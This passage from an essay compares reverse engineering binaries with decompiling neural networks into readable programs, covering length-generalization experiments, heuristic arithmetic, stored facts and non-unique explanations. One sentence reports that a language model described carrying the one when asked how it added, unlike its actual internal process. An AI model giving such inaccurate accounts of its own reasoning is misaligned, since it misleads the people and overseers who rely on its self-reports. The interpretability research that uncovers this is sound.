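The primitives in D-RASP programs are less transparent. The pipeline can replace a learned matrix with `k==q-1` even if this changes some answers, and the printed line looks the same whether the fit was perfect or barely good enough. The program also doesn't show what pruning removed. Next to each primitive, a decompiler could print how much the replacement lowered match accuracy, along with some inputs on which the program and the network disagree. Both are easy to compute, since the pipeline already runs the program and the network side by side.

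## Whether there is a source program to find

A skeptic could argue that the comparison between binaries and networks fails because a network may have no source program to recover. People write programs that are short and structured, because other people have to maintain them. A compiler turns such a program into a binary, and decompilation works because much of the structure survives. Training turns data and an objective directly into weights, with no program in between, so nothing guarantees that the weights contain a readable program.

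### Binaries without a readable source

If someone had written the ten instructions of `digit_sum` by hand, without ever using C, Ghidra would still print the same C-like loop, because its only input is the bytes, and those would be identical. Handwritten machine code is often harder to decompile, but that is because its author may ignore calling conventions or jump into the middle of another function, not because it lacks a C original.

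Recovering the source is not enough either if the source was itself generated. To process a programming language, developers often write down its grammar and use a tool such as Bison to turn it into a C program. That program is mostly large tables of numbers and a loop that looks up entries in them, and hardly anyone can read it. Even if a decompiler recovers the C perfectly, the analyst still has to work out the grammar.

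A readable decompilation therefore requires the binary to have a short, structured description, whether or not anyone wrote one beforehand. The skeptic is right that training doesn't start from such a description, and Olah agrees. He expects any interesting network to be harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel would be for someone who knew nothing about it. But he compares the work to biology, where researchers don't conclude that cells are impossible to understand just because they are hard to understand.

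Olah's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its neurons detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Other neurons detect curves, and researchers understood these well enough to rewrite their circuit from scratch. Nobody had designed the original circuit, so training can produce parts with a readable form. But researchers chose these examples because they were clear, and Olah says the same kind of network is also full of neurons that respond to many unrelated things.

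### Short programs and longer inputs

Huang and colleagues provide more systematic evidence, because they tried to decompile networks for 28 tasks. They wanted to test a conjecture by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2024) that transformers trained on short inputs can handle longer ones (length generalization) on tasks that have a short RASP program.

The idea is that a RASP program usually works the same way at every length. For example, averaging finds the most frequent letter whether the string has 10 letters or 150. If a short program solves the task at every length, it is one of the simplest ways to fit the short training strings, so training may well find it. Without such a program, the network has to fit the training strings some other way, which may not work on longer strings.

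Copying illustrates the difference. The seven-line program shown earlier works if no symbol repeats, because the current symbol occurs only once in the original string. If the string contains only two different symbols, the program fails because the current one occurs in many places. Matching the last few symbols instead of one also fails once the string is long enough. For example, only 128 sequences of seven such symbols are possible, so a string of 150 must repeat at least one. The network could also copy from a certain distance back, but that distance changes with the length of the string.

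Huang and colleagues trained their networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. During training they shifted the position numbers by random amounts, so the networks also learned vectors for the later positions. For each task they tried many combinations of network size, learning rate and dropout, and kept the network that did best on long strings. The tasks were 11 algorithmic problems, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For the languages, the network had to list the symbols that could come next at each position.

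| Tasks | Generalized and decompiled | Generalized, not decompiled | Did not generalize, decompiled | Did not generalize, not decompiled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The three failures on algorithmic tasks are weaker evidence than they look, because two of the networks hadn't fully learned their tasks and so can't be expected to contain neat programs for them. The tasks were copying strings of two symbols, adding binary numbers, and parity (deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones). The copying network was perfect on strings of up to 50 symbols but got none of the longest ones right. The addition network solved only half of the problems even at the lengths it had trained on, and the parity network solved 94%.

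Comparisons between networks trained on the same task are more convincing. In the counting task, the network reads two numbers, such as 12 and 16, and must write out all the numbers from the first to the second. Two one-layer networks of the same size differed only in learning rate, and both were perfect on short strings. On the longest strings, one got 95% right and the other got none right, and only the first could be decompiled.

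Of the 31 networks for algorithmic tasks, including snapshots taken during training, the method succeeded on all 13 that solved at least 90% of the longest strings and on none of the other 18. Eleven of the 31 are snapshots from two training runs, so they aren't independent cases. One snapshot of the network that copies strings without repeats solved 99.9% of the short strings but only 81% of the longest, and the method failed on it. The method succeeded on the finished network, which solved 99% of the longest.

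These results support the conjecture and show that training sometimes produces short programs even when no one explicitly requires them. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected networks that generalized well. The training also made memorizing hard, since every batch consisted of newly generated strings.

### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues suggest that networks that fail to generalize rely on entangled mechanisms that don't resemble programs. But the method can also fail on a network that generalizes, so its failure alone can't establish that a network works this way. The bracket-language networks for two, three, four and twelve levels of nesting all generalized, yet the method failed on the one for three.

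A short program for three levels certainly exists, because changing the limit in the four-level program from four open brackets to three produces one. The network for three levels also answered every test correctly at every length. It was the same size as the network for two levels but was trained with a different learning rate.

The obstacle was the varying divisor in layer normalization. The network may use the division to magnify small differences. In a string of 150 brackets, it has to detect one extra bracket, which changes the share of opening brackets by less than a percentage point. A program that included this division might be short and readable, but D-RASP has no operation for it.

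Even the successful networks did not all learn the simplest version. In the networks for two and twelve levels, attention weights opening and closing brackets differently, and the rest of the program has to correct for the difference. The shortest program came from the network for four levels.

Decompilation failed at the same step for the other four languages on which a network generalized but could not be decompiled. One of these languages consists of strings of zeros and ones without three zeros in a row. The last two symbols determine whether another zero may follow, so this task also has a short program.

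In another of the four, a string of zeros, ones and twos is complete if its last symbol other than 2 is a 0. The version of RASP the theory relies on can't express this language, so the theory predicts that transformers won't fully learn it. Yet the network passed every test. Huang and colleagues suspect that the tests were too easy. In a random string, the last symbol other than 2 is usually close by, so a network that uses only the most recent symbols would rarely make a mistake. If so, this network is one of those that don't generalize, and the failure to decompile it fits the theory.

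The test for success may also explain some failures. A program had to match its network on strings of up to 150 symbols, including lengths at which the network makes unpredictable mistakes that a short program is unlikely to reproduce. Huang and colleagues checked this on six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 symbols but did badly on the longest strings. Three of the six could be decompiled when a program had to match only up to 50 symbols. For the other three, making normalization linear still destroyed nearly all agreement, so these networks seem to solve even the short strings in a complicated way.

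The programs for the first three networks stop matching them on longer strings, so they don't explain why the networks fail there. Someone looking for faults in a network would need that explanation.

### Heuristics in place of an algorithm

Networks can also do well by combining shortcuts. In preliminary experiments, Huang and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a whole string belongs to a language. On some languages, including bracket languages, the networks learned shortcuts because most of the incorrect strings were too easy to reject.

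A network can identify balanced strings of brackets fairly accurately without tracking how the brackets nest. For strings of 20 brackets, it could check only that the string starts with an opening bracket, ends with a closing one, and contains ten of each. This check accepts every balanced string and only about 3% of the others. Unless the training data contains many strings from that 3%, training will do little to make the network track the nesting. Harder examples helped but did not solve the problem, so the researchers instead trained the networks to predict the allowed symbols at every position, which produced the networks with counting programs.

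Language models seem to do arithmetic with many partial rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced simple sums in several models to a small set of neurons. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the numbers, such as one number falling within a certain range, and raises the scores of answers that fit the pattern. Together, these neurons accounted for most of the models' accuracy, and the researchers found no single procedure like the one taught in school.

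Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a more orderly version in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, one part of the model estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, which is not what the researchers saw inside it.

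In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that language models use a real algorithm for addition. The three models they studied represent numbers as points along a helix and appear to add them by combining rotations, much as one adds hours on a clock. The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons, since a neuron that follows a rotation responds to regularly spaced numbers and can look like a separate rule for last digits.

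A collection of heuristics is still a program. People write such programs, for example spam filters that add up points from hundreds of rules. A decompiler could list the heuristics a network uses for addition, and a reader could understand each of them. But the reader couldn't tell from the list whether every sum comes out right, as they could from an algorithm that carries digits. To check a sum, they would have to run the heuristics on its numbers.

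### Tables in code and facts in weights

A binary contains data as well as instructions. A program that reports which sport an athlete plays might consist of a few lines of search code and a table of ten thousand names. A decompiler prints the code as code and the table as a table, and the table's length isn't considered a failure. Many programs also carry a table of 256 numbers for computing checksums, which a few lines of code can regenerate, but no such rule can generate the list of athletes.

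The same standard seems fair for networks. A language model that can give the sports of thousands of athletes can't be working them out with a short program, because the facts don't follow from anything shorter. A complete decompilation would have to include a long table of them, and the skeptic's demand for a short program makes sense only for the parts of a network that compute something.

Some of the programs that Huang and colleagues extracted contain tables. In the counting task, a matrix maps 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on. The network had to learn these pairs separately because the numbers are arbitrary symbols to it, but a reader recognizes the rule at once. In one of the formal languages, each string consists of some a's followed by some b's, and so on up to e. Its program needs no attention because a small table lists which symbols may follow each symbol. In one of the copying programs,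 the variable for three neighboring symbols has 16³, or 4,096, entries because the task uses 16 symbols, not counting special markers.

Finding the table is harder in a language model than in a binary. A binary's table occupies its own region of memory, and the code reads one entry without touching the others. The five layers discussed earlier, which look up an athlete's sport, use the same weights for all athletes, so no part of the file holds the entry for one person. A model file labels its matrices but has no labels showing which weights store facts and which compute, so the problem of separating code from data, which networks seemed to avoid, arises in another form.

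An analyst can still rebuild the table by giving the network one name after another and writing down the answers. The rebuilt table covers only the names the analyst tried, whereas a table in a binary can be read in full. It also doesn't explain how the network responds to a misspelled or made-up name.

### Several explanations of one network

Many source programs can compile to the same binary, such as the versions of `digit_sum` with `n > 0` and with `n != 0`. These programs differ mostly in notation, because they all compute the same function and pass the same values through the same registers.

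Explanations of the same network can differ in the steps they describe. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two of the ways to compute XOR are `(a | b) & ~(a & b)` and `(a & ~b) | (~a & b)`, which use different intermediate results.

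The researchers first looked for circuits by keeping part of the network and removing the rest. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Then they tried to read every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs has the activations 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible input pairs. It computes OR if everything above 0 counts as true, and AND if only 2 does. The researchers kept every combination of readings that fit together through all the layers, which gave an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

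They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that might hold their intermediate results. To test a match, they changed an intermediate result in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to neurons.

Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, at least up to four gates, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. A language model divides its capacity among many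 tasks, so it might allow fewer explanations, but nobody can count all the explanations in a model of that size.

For decompilation, these totals overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, but an extracted program needn't depend on which neurons carry out the algorithm. Huang and colleagues got the same program for the most frequent letter from seven graphs, which would count as seven explanations. Treating each neuron as simply true or false also discards information that the network may use. But the XOR network matched two different algorithms, so removing such duplicates would still leave more than one explanation.

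The exact translation into D-RASP doesn't require choosing between programs, because the weights determine the whole program, including any redundant computation. Pruning introduces alternatives, since different parts could be left out. Repeated pruning runs mostly gave similar results, which shows that the method is consistent, but a different method might still find another short program that matches the network just as well.

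Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternative circuits in three pretrained language models with one to two billion parameters. Each question took two steps. One, for example, led from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate answer, Simba in this example. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer to the correct one. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that in 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each cause this change.

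Yavuz also found that the neurons' effects roughly add up, so the neurons may work like votes, and these groups need not be alternative algorithms. Suppose the right answer leads by 3.5 points and each neuron takes away one point. Any four neurons then reverse the answer, and 12 neurons contain three separate groups of four. If the lead is 6.5 points, reversing the answer takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven out of 12 must overlap. This would also explain why separate groups were rarer when the model was more confident, which Yavuz noticed only after looking at some of the data.

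Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to their result. Requiring the simplest explanation doesn't help much, because many explanations in their experiments were equally simple, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. A stricter test would require an explanation to account for everything in the network, including the parts it leaves out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes matching under interventions as necessary but not sufficient, and criticizes such a test for allowing only a pass or a fail when explanations may be partly right.

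Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it serves its purpose. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same motions. Whether this reply works for a decompiled network depends on how the program will be used. Any program that agrees with the network on the relevant inputs is enough to predict its answers. But someone who wants to remove a behavior by editing the weights has to find every part of the network that can produce it, so a program that describes only one of those parts is not enough.
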